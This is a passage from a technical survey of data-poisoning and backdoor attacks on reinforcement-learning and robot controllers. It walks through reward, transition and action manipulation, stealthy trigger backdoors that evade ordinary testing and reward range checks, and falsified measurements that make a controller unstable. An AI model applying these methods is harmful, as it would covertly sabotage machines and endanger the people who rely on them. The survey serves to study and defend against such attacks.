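$P$ and $\hat P$ are the original and altered transition probabilities, and $\chi_0$ measures how far the target action initially trails each rival. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how much the possible next states of different actions overlap. $\Lambda$ is zero for rivals that already trail by enough. Moving all of an action's probability to different next states counts as a change of 2, so $\Lambda$ limits the share of the probability that the attacker has to move. The upper bound, which applies when the condition above holds, is more informative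 than the lower bound, which rules out very little because it contains the factor $\delta$, set to 0.0001 in the experiments.

In one experiment, the agent moved left or right along a chain of four states. Each move worked 90% of the time and otherwise landed the agent in a random state. Two states had a reward of 0.5, one had −0.5, and the researchers varied the reward of the fourth. The attacker wanted the agent always to move right, and wanted that policy to outscore every other policy by a set margin. Changing the rewards worked for every margin tested, up to 1, but changing only the transitions could not achieve a margin above 0.85.

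A longer version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), also covers agents that discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit in the chain was 0.75. Changing rewards and transitions together could require much smaller changes overall than changing either alone. Changing the transitions has the most effect where the possible next states differ greatly in value. By that reasoning, a walking robot, for which falling is much worse than staying upright, would be an easier target than a machine whose states are all about equally good.

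Like the tabular reward attacks, these calculations do not apply directly to a walking robot, but later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Wu and colleagues describe an attack on the dynamics that was trained against known learners and then used against unknown ones. Its results depended on how much the learners explored. Researchers have also tried malicious simulators on policies for physical robots.

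### False predictions in a learned world model

Some agents learn the dynamics explicitly. They train a neural network, called a world model, to predict the next state from the current state and action, and they use it to plan. One such agent, TD-MPC2, predicts the results of 512 action sequences, each three steps long, and carries out the first action of the best one before planning again.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attacked the data that developers use to update such a model. The model had learned from a million clean transitions before its developers fine-tuned it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could change the recorded next state in up to 10% of the new transitions, but left the starting states, actions and rewards unchanged. For comparison, the researchers also tested random changes that were not aimed at producing a harmful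 model. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Task | Clean data | Random changes | Targeted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged running | 637 | 607 | 478 |
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 |
| Two-legged running (Cheetah) | 838 | 830 | 806 |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 |

The damage ranged from 4% for Cheetah to 25% for the four-legged runner. In the pushing task, random changes did more harm than targeted ones. These settings favoured concealment over damage, and Hu and colleagues caused larger losses when they gave concealment less priority.

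The altered records looked ordinary. For the four-legged runner, their average distance from the original model's predictions rose only from 0.051 to 0.052. The updated model's errors were easier to see, rising from 0.052 to 0.064 in that task and from 0.080 to 0.171 in the pushing task, but they appear only once the agent is using the model. In the main tests, the attacker knew the model's design and weights and aimed only to lower the return rather than teach the agent a particular behaviour.

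### Actions altered on the way to the environment

An attacker can also replace the agent's actions before they take effect, without changing the physics. The agent then credits the result to the action it chose rather than the one carried out. To the agent, this looks the same as a change in the dynamics.

In *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this attack for continuous states and actions. An agent will rarely match a continuous target action exactly, so the attacker accepts any action within a set distance of it. As in an efficient reward attack, the attacker leaves acceptable actions alone and makes the others look worse, here by replacing them with poor ones.

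The proof rests on two main assumptions. The best policy that the attacker would accept must do better, in every state, than the worst available action. Otherwise the attacker would have nothing worse to substitute. The agent must also have sublinear regret, meaning that its total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than training time. An attacker who knows the whole task then needs at most

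$$\frac{\text{Regret} + 2H^2\sqrt{\ln(1/p)\cdot \text{Regret}}}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

replacements with probability at least $1-p$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest lead that the best acceptable policy has over the worst action. If that lead is small, the attack needs more replacements. The total is still sublinear.

An attacker who sees only the states, actions and rewards must use some replacements to find out which actions are bad. Luo and colleagues proved that the total number of replacements is still sublinear under two further conditions. The agent's regret must stay sublinear even though the attacker's behaviour changes during training, and similar states and actions must have similar values.

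The experiments tested both attackers on a slider that moves along a rail and a vehicle that moves on a plane. Against the PPO and TD3 algorithms, more than 98% of the trained policy's actions fell within the accepted distance of the target. Against DDPG, an older algorithm, the figure was above 99% for the slider but only 71% to 84% for the vehicle. The vehicle's accepted distance was fairly generous, at 0.31 where each part of the action ranged from −1 to 1. Both tasks were also very simple, with ten steps per episode. The results support the theory but are weak evidence about how the attacks would perform on a robot with twelve joints.

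### Gaps in recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try an action to find out whether a record is true. It also learns poorly about situations that are rare in the data. A standard measure of this problem compares how often a policy visits a state and takes an action there, $d^\pi(s,a)$, with how often that pair appears in the data, $\mu(s,a)$:

$$C = \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

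If a driving policy spends 2% of its time on a kind of turn that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio for that turn is 20. The upper bound on the error in the agent's Q-values grows in proportion to $C$.

Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the measure to sequences of actions. They argue that for a sequence of $l$ steps the ratio can reach $C^l$, so a $C$ of 2 could become 32 over five steps. The derivation assumes that $C$ also limits how much more often the policy picks an action in a given state than that action appears there in the data, which does not follow from the definition. A higher limit on the error also does not show that the error itself has grown, so the experiments matter more than the formula.

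In these experiments the attacker altered 1% of the data, changing states and actions by no more than 5%, and concentrated on rare sequences. The attacker found those sequences either in the raw data or in features that another agent had learned from clean data. The table shows average returns across four learning algorithms. The first three tasks involve simulated legged robots, and Carla is a driving simulator.

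| Task | Clean data | Poisoned, using raw data | Poisoned, using learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 2,203 | 285 | 161 |
| Hopper | 2,613 | 315 | 199 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,456 | 641 | 527 |
| Carla | 283 | 92 | 46 |

On average, returns fell by 83% with raw data and 90% with learned features. An attacker with access to only 1% of the Walker2D data still reduced one algorithm's return by 70%.

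One of the four algorithms was behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards. Its return in Hopper fell from 3,450 to 384. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack works on many kinds of learner, but their analysis cannot explain the drop because it is about Q-values, which behaviour cloning does not use. The drop is surprising because the attack made only small changes to 1% of the records, and behaviour cloning learns from all of them.

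### Other people's policies as a source of bad data

Agents that compete or cooperate also learn from one another's behaviour. As a shortcut, developers commonly download a trained agent for their own agent to practise against. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious practice partner can plant a backdoor using only legal moves. The partner cannot read or change the victim's observations, rewards or weights, but it can reward the victim indirectly by playing to lose after the victim does what the attacker wants.

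The victim's experience in this attack is misleading because the partner behaves in a way that later opponents will not. The signals themselves are accurate, since the victim does win those points and the game follows its normal rules.

The main tests used three two-player Atari games: Pong, Boxing and Surround. In the paper's main result, the attacker corrupted 3% of the data and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. The 3% is the probability that the partner started the trigger during live training, not a share of a stored dataset. The 91.3% success rate was the highest among twelve combinations of game, algorithm and network, and the lowest was 31.4%. Networks with a memory of earlier steps were more vulnerable, with success rates of 39% to 91%, compared with 31% to 67% for networks without one.

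The harm depended on how often an opponent used the trigger after training. The most vulnerable Boxing agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 75.1 when the opponent spent 5% of its time on the trigger, and to 13.1 at 30%. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as hard to notice during training, but it sometimes weakened normal play. One Pong agent scored 15.3 without any trigger, compared with 18.9 for an agent trained with an honest partner. Many robots train alone and would not face this attack. It matters more for racing drones, teams of robots and vehicles that practise among simulated traffic.

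### False measurements and unstable controllers

Engineers also design controllers from recorded data without reinforcement learning. They apply varied inputs to a machine, record its responses, and calculate a feedback rule from the records. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who falsifies these records.

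The machine is a linear system, whose next state is $x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k$, where $u_k$ is the control input. The designer chooses a matrix $K$ and sets $u_k = K x_k$. The machine and controller then form a closed loop:

$$x_{k+1} = (A + BK)\,x_k$$

The closed loop is stable if the state returns to zero from any starting point. This happens exactly when every eigenvalue of $A+BK$ has a magnitude below 1. With a single state variable, $A+BK$ is a number. A disturbance halves at each step if that number is 0.5, but grows more than 600-fold in ten steps if it is 1.9.

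An ordinary wiring mistake can produce false records that lead a designer to choose a destabilizing controller. Suppose the true system is $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$, but crossed wires during the test make the input's effect appear reversed. The designer chooses $u_k = 0.7x_k$, expecting a closed-loop factor of 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. With the wires correctly connected, the factor is 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9.

Digge and colleagues proved that an attacker can falsify the records so that every controller the designer might reasonably choose makes the real system unstable. The attacker sees the true records and rewrites only the measured states. They do not need to know $A$, $B$ or the design method. The theorem assumes that:

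- the system is linear, does not change over time, and is controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can bring it to any state
- the sensors measure the full state
- the test inputs vary enough to reveal the system's behaviour
- the designer uses linear feedback that would stabilise the system implied by the records.

Any competent designer would try to satisfy the last assumption. Careful design gives no protection here, because the better the controller fits the false system, the more reliably the theorem applies.

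The researchers tested the attack on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, using 15 recorded steps. The design software reported success, but the real system's state then grew exponentially. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise. But when the falsified records had to form one continuous run, their values soon grew far larger than the true ones. Digge and colleagues call such records difficult to detect because they are consistent with a possible linear system, but an engineer who knew the machine's normal operating range might well notice them.

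The theorem does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. A neural-network policy is usually nonlinear, and its training maximises return without guaranteeing stability. But if engineers fit a simulator to falsified measurements, an agent trained in it would learn the false dynamics too. Digge and colleagues did not test that case. In a real machine, the state of an unstable loop would not grow forever, because the commands grow with it until they reach the motors' limits.

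## Harmful behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present

Most of the attacks described so far make a controller worse at its job, so its developers may notice the problem in testing. A backdoor is harder to notice because the harmful behaviour appears only when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present. For example, a backdoored one-joint arm would normally lift when it was low, as it should, but would stay put if the trigger appeared in its sensor readings.

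### The two objectives

The attacker wants the controller to misbehave when the trigger is present and to work properly when it is absent. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write the aim of attack success as

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\pi^{+}(a^{+}\mid \delta(s))\,\right]$$

where $\pi^+$ is the poisoned policy, $a^+$ is the target action and $\delta(s)$ is the state $s$ with the trigger added. The quantity in the formula is the attack success rate, the probability that the agent takes the target action, averaged over states. The aim of preserving clean performance is

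$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\left|V^{\pi^{+}}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy that the same algorithm learned without interference, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ in the original task. A small difference means that the poisoned agent does its proper job about as well as a clean one.

For continuous commands, such as those to a robot's joints, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, count an attack as successful only if every part of the action falls within a set distance of the target. On a robot with twelve joints, all twelve commands must be close. They measure clean performance as a ratio of returns over $N$ test episodes:

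$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{G_k(\pi^{+})}{G_k(\pi)}$$

A value of 1 means that the backdoor does not reduce the controller's performance in ordinary use. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because a looser tolerance or a smaller set of actions makes success easier. A rate of 100% means only that the controller takes the target action, which may not cause damage.

### Why ordinary tests can miss a backdoor

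Tests can reveal the harmful behaviour only if the trigger appears during testing, and a trigger can be far rarer than an ordinary fault. If an ordinary fault appears in 1% of episodes, 500 independent test episodes have less than a 1% chance of missing it. If a trigger appears by chance in one episode in a million, the same number of tests has a 99.95% chance of missing it. Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because the attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs naturally.

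Inspecting the controller may not help either. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, point out that a reviewer could spot an explicit "if triggered" branch in a program. In a neural network, the same learned rule exists only as numbers among the weights. The training record can look normal too. In one SleeperNets experiment, the poisoned agent's returns during training were indistinguishable from a clean agent's.

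### The first results, in Atari games

Backdoors were already a known problem for image classifiers. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted them in agents that learned to play six Atari games. They considered two attackers. The stronger one ran the training for a client and could change the agent's observations, actions and rewards. The weaker one had tampered with the training environment and could change only observations and rewards. Neither could change the learning algorithm or the network's design.

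Altering 20,000 of the 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough for attacks with a target action. The table gives the average number of game states that passed before the agent lost a life in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle.

| Agent | Trigger absent | Trigger present throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 613 | 723 |
| Target action, stronger attacker | 660 | 24 |
| Target action, weaker attacker | 621 | 26 |
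| Random actions | 741 | 20 |

With no trigger, the poisoned agents lasted about as long as the clean one, and the differences were small compared with the variation between games. The trigger did not harm the clean agent, so the failures came from the training, not from the trigger blocking the agent's view. The weaker attacker did almost as well as the stronger one. Teaching the agent to act randomly, however, took more altered states.

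These experiments show that a backdoor is possible with very little altered data, at least in simple games, but they don't show when it will work.

### Why fixed reward changes can fail

The TrojDRL attack used fixed reward changes. When the trigger was present, the agent received a bonus of size $c$ for the target action and an equal penalty for any other. Rathbun and colleagues proved that using fixed reward changes does not always work, and gave two small tasks as counterexamples.

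In one example, the agent can take the target action and collect $c$, or accept a penalty of $c$ and reach a state where it earns $c$ at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later rewards are worth $9c$, so refusing the target action is worth $8c$ in total, compared with $c$ for taking it. Increasing $c$ does not help the attacker, because it raises both values in the same proportion.

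The other counterexample concerns clean performance and shows how a bonus for one action can also distort behaviour when no trigger is present. The agent can take a short or a long route to a finish, and the short one is better. But every extra step is another chance for the trigger to appear and for the agent to collect the bonus. If the trigger appears on a share $\beta$ of steps, the agent learns to prefer the long route whenever the discount factor is above $1-\beta$. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, that means a discount factor above 0.995, so the problem is mild at low poisoning rates.

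The SleeperNets attack instead adjusts each altered reward according to the return the agent can expect afterwards, so the later consequences of the target action no longer discourage the agent from taking it. Rathbun and colleagues proved that any optimal policy for the altered task always takes the target action when the trigger is present and acts optimally in the original task when the trigger is absent. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally, and it applies only to optimal policies, which deep reinforcement learning does not always find.

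The attacker in this study has broken into the machine that runs the training. After each episode, they can read the whole record and edit the observations and rewards before the agent learns from them. The researchers tested agents trained with PPO on six simulated tasks, including two Atari games, a car that merges on a motorway and a wheeled robot that navigates by lidar. When they added the trigger to every observation in an episode, the agents chose the target action 100% of the time in all six tasks, averaged over three runs. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents' returns were at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's.

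These were the best results from several settings. With smaller reward changes, success in the motorway task fell to roughly 30%. The comparison with earlier work also somewhat favours SleeperNets. A version of TrojDRL scored 57% in the motorway task, but the researchers had removed its ability to change the agent's actions so that both attacks had similar access.

### Rewards within a task's natural range

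The main weakness of SleeperNets, which its designers acknowledge, is that the altered rewards can grow without limit. In the Atari game Q\*bert, normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the unrestricted attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple range check would catch these. Many training programs also clip or rescale rewards automatically, which can remove most of the effect of the altered rewards.

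Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked what an attacker can achieve while keeping every reward inside the task's natural range. They began with a small counterexample. From the starting state, the target action ends the episode and earns nothing. The other action earns nothing at first but leads to a state that pays 1 at every later step. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it is worth

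$$\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\cdots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 9 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the most that the attacker can do is to pay 1 for the target action and 0 for the other. The target action is then worth 1, and the agent still prefers the other action by 8.

Without the limit, the attacker could succeed by giving a reward of more than 9 for the target action. If the discount factor were 0.99, the reward would have to exceed 99. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often in training, as the stronger TrojDRL attacker did, doesn't help either, because the agent still learns that the action is worth only 1.

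The inception attack edits the record of a finished episode so that the agent credits the target action with a good result that another action produced. In the counterexample, this makes the target action worth 10 in the triggered state and the other action worth 9, while every reward stays between 0 and 1. The attacker needs the same access as in SleeperNets plus the ability to edit recorded actions. Rathbun and colleagues proved guarantees similar to those for SleeperNets for an idealised version of the attack, but the practical version has to estimate which actions lead to good results.

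They compared three attacks on seven simulated tasks, with all rewards kept within the range seen so far in training. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Share of steps altered | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 23% | 56% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 14% | 11% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
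| Computer-network defence | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 93% |
| Motorway merging | 10% | 1% | 2% | 62% |
| Wheeled robot | 0.1% | 54% | 87% | 100% |

SleeperNets reached 100% success in four of these tasks with unrestricted rewards. Under the limit, it kept that rate only in Breakout and almost never worked in the motorway task. The inception attack worked well in most tasks, with clean returns broadly similar to those under the other attacks. It was less reliable in network defence, where halving the share of altered steps reduced success from 93% to 31%.

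Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Breakout is easy to attack because a single action rarely matters. In the motorway task, the target action can cause a crash that ends the episode at once, and the rewards are always positive, so the attacker cannot penalise the agent for choosing a different action. A command that made a walking robot fall immediately might be hard to teach for similar reasons, but none of the seven tasks involves a walking robot.

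### Fixing one action or switching the whole policy

All the attacks above are action-level backdoors, in which the trigger produces a particular action. In a policy-level backdoor, the attacker chooses an outcome, such as failing the task, and does not care which actions bring it about. Wang and colleagues describe the simplest form as a switch between two policies:

$$\pi(s)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if triggered}\\ \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

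They trained a single network to imitate this switch. Their attacker has complete control of the training, as a contractor or the publisher of a ready-made policy would. They tested the attack in four contests between simulated walking bodies with 8 or 17 joints. The trigger was the opponent standing still, so nobody had to tamper with the victim's sensors. The network also needed memory, because it had to keep failing after the opponent started moving again. Over 1,000 games per contest, the trigger reduced the victim's win rate by 17% to 37%. This effect is much weaker than the success rates for single actions might suggest, although the two measurements are very different.

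An attacker can also plant a policy-level backdoor through a shared dataset. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, express the goal as making the poisoned policy $\pi$ resemble a normal policy $\pi_n$ without the trigger and a deliberately bad policy $\pi_w$ with it:

$$\min\ \sum_s \text{Dist}\left[\pi(s),\pi_n(s)\right]+\sum_s \text{Dist}\left[\pi(s+\delta),\pi_w(s)\right]$$

Here $s+\delta$ is a state with the trigger, and Dist measures how differently two policies choose actions. The attacker can alter the dataset but cannot access the training process or the task itself. Gong and colleagues altered 10% of the data for three simulated robot tasks and one driving task, then trained agents with nine offline learning algorithms. Without the trigger, performance fell by only 3.4% on average. When the trigger was present for 5% of an episode, average returns fell by 54% to 65% in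 the robot tasks and 47% in the driving task. Further training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor.

A trigger can make an agent pursue a different goal instead of failing. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), the attacker has a separate reward function, and the backdoored policy pursues that reward when the trigger is active. A controller that competently does a different job might be harder to recognise as faulty than one that falls or crashes.

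In a physical machine, action-level and policy-level backdoors differ in how long they take to do harm. A policy that runs at 50 hertz replaces its command every 0.02 seconds, so one bad action may have little effect unless the trigger stays present. A policy-level backdoor can steer the machine towards a bad outcome over many steps. Dai and colleagues argue that action-level control is still dangerous, because one bad action at a critical moment can be irreversible and an attacker can repeat the trigger to produce a longer sequence of bad actions.

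Their own attack modifies a finished model rather than interfering with its training. It is aimed at models that learn to reproduce recorded sequences of actions. Changing the rewards had almost no effect on these models, while the choice of target action mattered much more. In preliminary tests on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the success rate was at least 99% for targets at either end of the action range but only 11% for a target in the middle.

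### How common training methods change vulnerability

The studies above mostly used standard training programs. Networks can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, over a long training run, so developers now often add techniques to help preserve it. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined how seven such techniques affect backdoors. Of its 14,664 cases, 9,024 used one technique or none and 5,640 used combinations. The cases covered four action-level attacks, including TrojDRL, SleeperNets and the later UNIDOOR, which also works on continuous commands. The nine tasks ranged from balancing a pole to three simulated robots.

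They considered an attacker who plants the backdoor while the developer trains the agent, and another who downloads a finished agent, trains it further and publishes the altered copy.

The techniques made little difference to attack success during the original training, but had larger effects when the attacker altered a finished agent. Limiting the size of the network's weights, for instance, reduced attack success by 17% on average. But it also reduced clean performance by 20%, so it would make a poor defence.

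Only one technique, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), strengthened the backdoors. SAM looks for weights that still work well after small changes. At each update, it adjusts the network using the errors from a nearby set of weights that performs worse. The table shows SAM's effect on finished agents in the three robot tasks, averaged over the attacks.

| Technique | Attack success rate | Clean performance |
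|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 0.745 |
| SAM | 32.6% | 0.814 |
| SAM with other techniques, worst case | 41.8% | 0.915 |

Ma, Lin and colleagues attribute this to how the agent learns a backdoor. It has to learn the link between trigger and action from a few examples with unusually large rewards, and later updates easily disturb what it has learned. SAM gives these examples more influence and moves the network towards weights that later updates disturb less. The backdoor and the proper task then compete less, which would explain why clean performance also rose.

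The researchers also state that combining techniques tends to make backdoors worse, but their results support this only for combinations that include SAM. The two combinations without it weakened the attacks, though no more than a single technique did. Avoiding SAM may not protect a developer against an attacker who retrains a downloaded agent, since that attacker can presumably choose whether to use it.

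Even in the worst case, the attacks on robot tasks succeeded less than half the time, far below the 100% that SleeperNets reached on its own test tasks. Continuous commands are harder to control precisely, and these figures average over four attacks and many target actions. The low success rates suggest that results from games overstate how reliably an attacker could control a robot's joints.

### How realistic the access is

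A dishonest contractor has a reason to plant a backdoor in a controller, because the backdoored controller can still pass the client's tests. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can read and rewrite a victim's observations or rewards would have no need for a backdoor. This seems only partly right. Such an attacker could certainly do damage more directly, but a client would reject an obviously broken controller.

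SleeperNets and the inception attack assume that an outsider breaks into the training machine. Such an attacker has less reason to tamper with training, because they would have to edit records throughout the run without being noticed, and replacing the finished policy might be easier.

Other routes need less access but have their own difficulties. The dataset attack requires no break-in, but a single contributor would find it hard to alter 10% of a large shared collection, and the change would be conspicuous. Republishing an altered model is easy, and Liu and colleagues note that users have downloaded more than 2.6 billion pre-trained models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. Most of these are probably language or image models, however. A robot's policy depends on the robot's body and low-level controller, which limits how many people could reuse it. The Daze attack in *Beware Untrusted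 Simulators* needs only a malicious simulator.

The attacker also has to set off the backdoor after the robot is in use. TrojDRL, SleeperNets and the inception study all added the trigger by editing the agent's observations in software. For the wheeled robot in the SleeperNets tests, the trigger was a lidar reading that could not occur in the simulated task. This satisfies the assumption in the proof, but an attacker might be unable to produce such a reading in the physical world. A robot that senses only its own joints and rotation would be even harder to trigger from outside. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes that an attacker may control a real robot's camera input but not its other sensor readings.

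## How poisoned controllers come to issue extreme motor commands

A motor command can be excessive in three different ways. In the earlier PD example, the controller asked a joint's motor for 10 newton-metres. Suppose that motor can produce at most 30. If the policy had set the target angle at 2.5 radians instead of 0.8, the same formula would have asked for 78 newton-metres, which is more than the motor can deliver. The motor would then saturate and deliver 30. For a command $u$ and a limit $u_{\max}$, the machine receives

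$$u_{\text{applied}} = \max(-u_{\max},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u))$$

A command for 30 newton-metres is within the motor's range but might overheat the motor or wear its gears if it lasted for minutes. A command for 10 newton-metres might not harm the motor but still be wrong for the situation, for example if it straightens a knee that has to bend for the next step.

Each problem needs a different safeguard. A torque cap deals with the request for 78 newton-metres. Preventing overheating requires tracking how long the motor has been under heavy load. A torque limit alone can't catch the badly timed push, because whether the push is harmful depends on what the robot is doing.

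In research on poisoned policies, software usually keeps commands within a permitted range. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, for example, a wheeled robot's policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, which software scales to a forward speed of 0 to 0.22 metres per second and a turning rate of up to 2 radians per second in either direction. An attacker who poisons this policy can't make it command a higher speed, but might make it drive the robot into a wall at a permitted speed.

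### Why attackers choose commands at the limit

In some documented attacks, the attacker trains the policy to issue extreme commands. Dai and colleagues note that earlier studies of action-level backdoors commonly chose a target action at the edge of the permitted range. Rathbun and colleagues set every command for their simulated robots to its lowest value because this made the robots fall or stop moving.

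Commands at the limit also seem easier to teach, as the preliminary tests by Dai and colleagues suggested. The likely reason is that many policies pass their raw output through a function such as tanh, which compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. Any raw output above about 1.8 produces a command within 0.05 of the upper limit, while a command within 0.05 of zero requires a raw output between about −0.05 and 0.05.

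Controllers that nobody has poisoned often use extreme commands too. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain this with a result from optimal control theory. In a simplified model with one motor, the best action $a$ at each moment maximises

$$k\,a - c(a), \qquad -1 \le a \le 1$$

where $k$ measures how much a push in the positive direction improves later rewards, and $c(a)$ is the penalty for effort. If effort costs nothing, the expression is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end of the range. The controller should then push as hard as it can in one direction or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. With a penalty of $a^2$, the best action is $k/2$, which is a moderate command unless $k$ is large.

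Seyde and colleagues restricted agents to the minimum or maximum command for each joint. Across eight simulated tasks and four learning algorithms, these agents generally scored about as well as agents that could use the full range. The unrestricted agents also tended to settle on the extremes, especially in walking and running tasks. Frequent extreme commands are therefore weak evidence of poisoning.

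### Driving a pendulum and a walker to their limits

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest tests of this kind of backdoor, trying 53 designs on 11 simulated tasks with three learning algorithms. Their attacker can change the victim's stored experience and adjusts the altered rewards as training proceeds, instead of fixing them in advance. When the attacker planted one backdoor at a time, the average success rate was 85%, compared with 58% for fixed rewards like TrojDRL's. Of the 25 designs for tasks with continuous commands, 21 used only commands at the limit.

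The researchers then kept the trigger active throughout six of the simpler tasks to measure how much harm the backdoors did. In one task, the controller has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. In another, a two-legged walker has to cross uneven ground.

| Task | Score without trigger | Triggered command | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −160.47 | Maximum torque to the left | −1,370.29 |
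| Pendulum | −160.47 | Maximum torque to the right | −1,235.02 |
| Walker | 216.94 | Maximum motor speed, in either direction | −117.44 and −111.68 |

For comparison, a random policy scored −1,377.00 on the pendulum, and the triggered walker did about as badly as a random one. The backdoor therefore removed the benefit of both controllers' training, but the results were no worse than random commands would have produced. Ma, Zhou and colleagues attribute the walker's falls to excessive torque, although the triggered command sets the motors' speed.

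A constant command did more harm in some of the other tasks. In one, a cart had balanced a pole for an average of 495 steps. When the backdoor pushed the cart steadily in one direction, the pole fell after about 10 steps, sooner than under a random policy. In another, a car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill. When it accelerated constantly to the right, it failed to reach the top even in 10,000 steps, whereas a random policy got there in about 7,300 on average.

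### Failing the task and damaging the machine

All of these scores measure failure at the task, and they contain almost no information about strain on a motor. Gymnasium's *Pendulum* page, which documents the standard version of the task, gives the reward for each step as

$$r = -\left(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,\tau^2\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ the speed of rotation and $\tau$ the torque. The simulator limits the torque to 2 newton-metres in either direction, so the last term never costs more than 0.004 per step. An episode lasts 200 steps. If the motor ran at full torque throughout, the penalty for torque would be 0.8 points out of a total loss of more than 1,200. Nearly all of the loss comes from the pendulum being in the wrong position or moving too fast.

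The walker's score also doesn't indicate damage. According to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* page, a fall subtracts 100 points, while applying torque subtracts only a small amount. A fall alone would account for most of the triggered scores of −117 and −112. A real robot's motors might keep straining against the floor after a fall, but the simulated episode ends as soon as the walker's body touches the ground.

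A controller can score poorly while putting very little strain on its motor. In another of the six tasks, the controller has to swing a two-link chain above a set height. The backdoor made the motor apply minimal torque, so the chain stayed still and the controller failed every time. This probably would not have damaged a real motor.

Seyde and colleagues' bang-bang controllers earned high scores, but the researchers warn that abrupt switching can wear out a real machine faster. They found that penalizing effort could reduce this behaviour but also discouraged agents from exploring during training.

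These simulations show that an attacker can make a policy hold a command at its limit. None of them tracks motor temperature, gear wear or the load at which a part breaks, so they do not show what this would do to a physical machine.

### When the controller no longer stabilises the machine

A controller can also issue extreme commands without having learned any particular one. This happens when its corrections are too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction, so that errors grow and the commands grow with them. Digge and colleagues proved that falsified test records can lead a designer to choose such a controller.

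A textbook calculation shows how this kind of failure develops. It illustrates instability in general and does not describe a reported attack. The machine is the one from the crossed-wires example, now correctly wired, and its state $x$ measures how far it is from where it should be:

$$x' = 1.2x + u, \qquad u = Kx$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $u$ the command. Without any command, the error grows by 20% a step. With $K=-0.7$, the error halves at each step. With $K=-0.1$, the controller still pushes in the right direction, but not hard enough. Each step multiplies the error by 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so it grows by 10% a step.

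Suppose now that the error starts at 1 and that the motor can't deliver a command larger than 1.

| Step | Size of error | Size of command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.26 |
| 17 | 5.05 | 0.51 |
| 25 | 10.83 | 1.08 |

The command starts at a tenth of the limit and passes it after 25 steps, which would be half a second for a policy running at 50 hertz. After that, the motor delivers only its limit of 1 however large the error becomes, and the error's growth rate rises from 10% a step towards 20%, the rate without control.

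By then it is too late for a better controller to take over. The strongest correction changes an error of $x$ into $1.2x - 1$, which is smaller than $x$ only if $x$ is below 5. From an error of 4, a controller with $K=-0.7$ can still recover, although the first step reduces the error to 3.8 instead of 2. From an error of 6, the next values are 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73, and no controller can bring the machine back with this motor. *Power System Supplementary Damping Controllers in the Presence of Saturation* (2017) applies the same idea to electricity grids, defining the null controllable region as the set of states from which a limited command can still steer the system back.

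In the example, the error passes 5 at step 17, when the command is only about half its limit. A monitor triggered by motor saturation would raise the alarm eight steps after recovery had become impossible.

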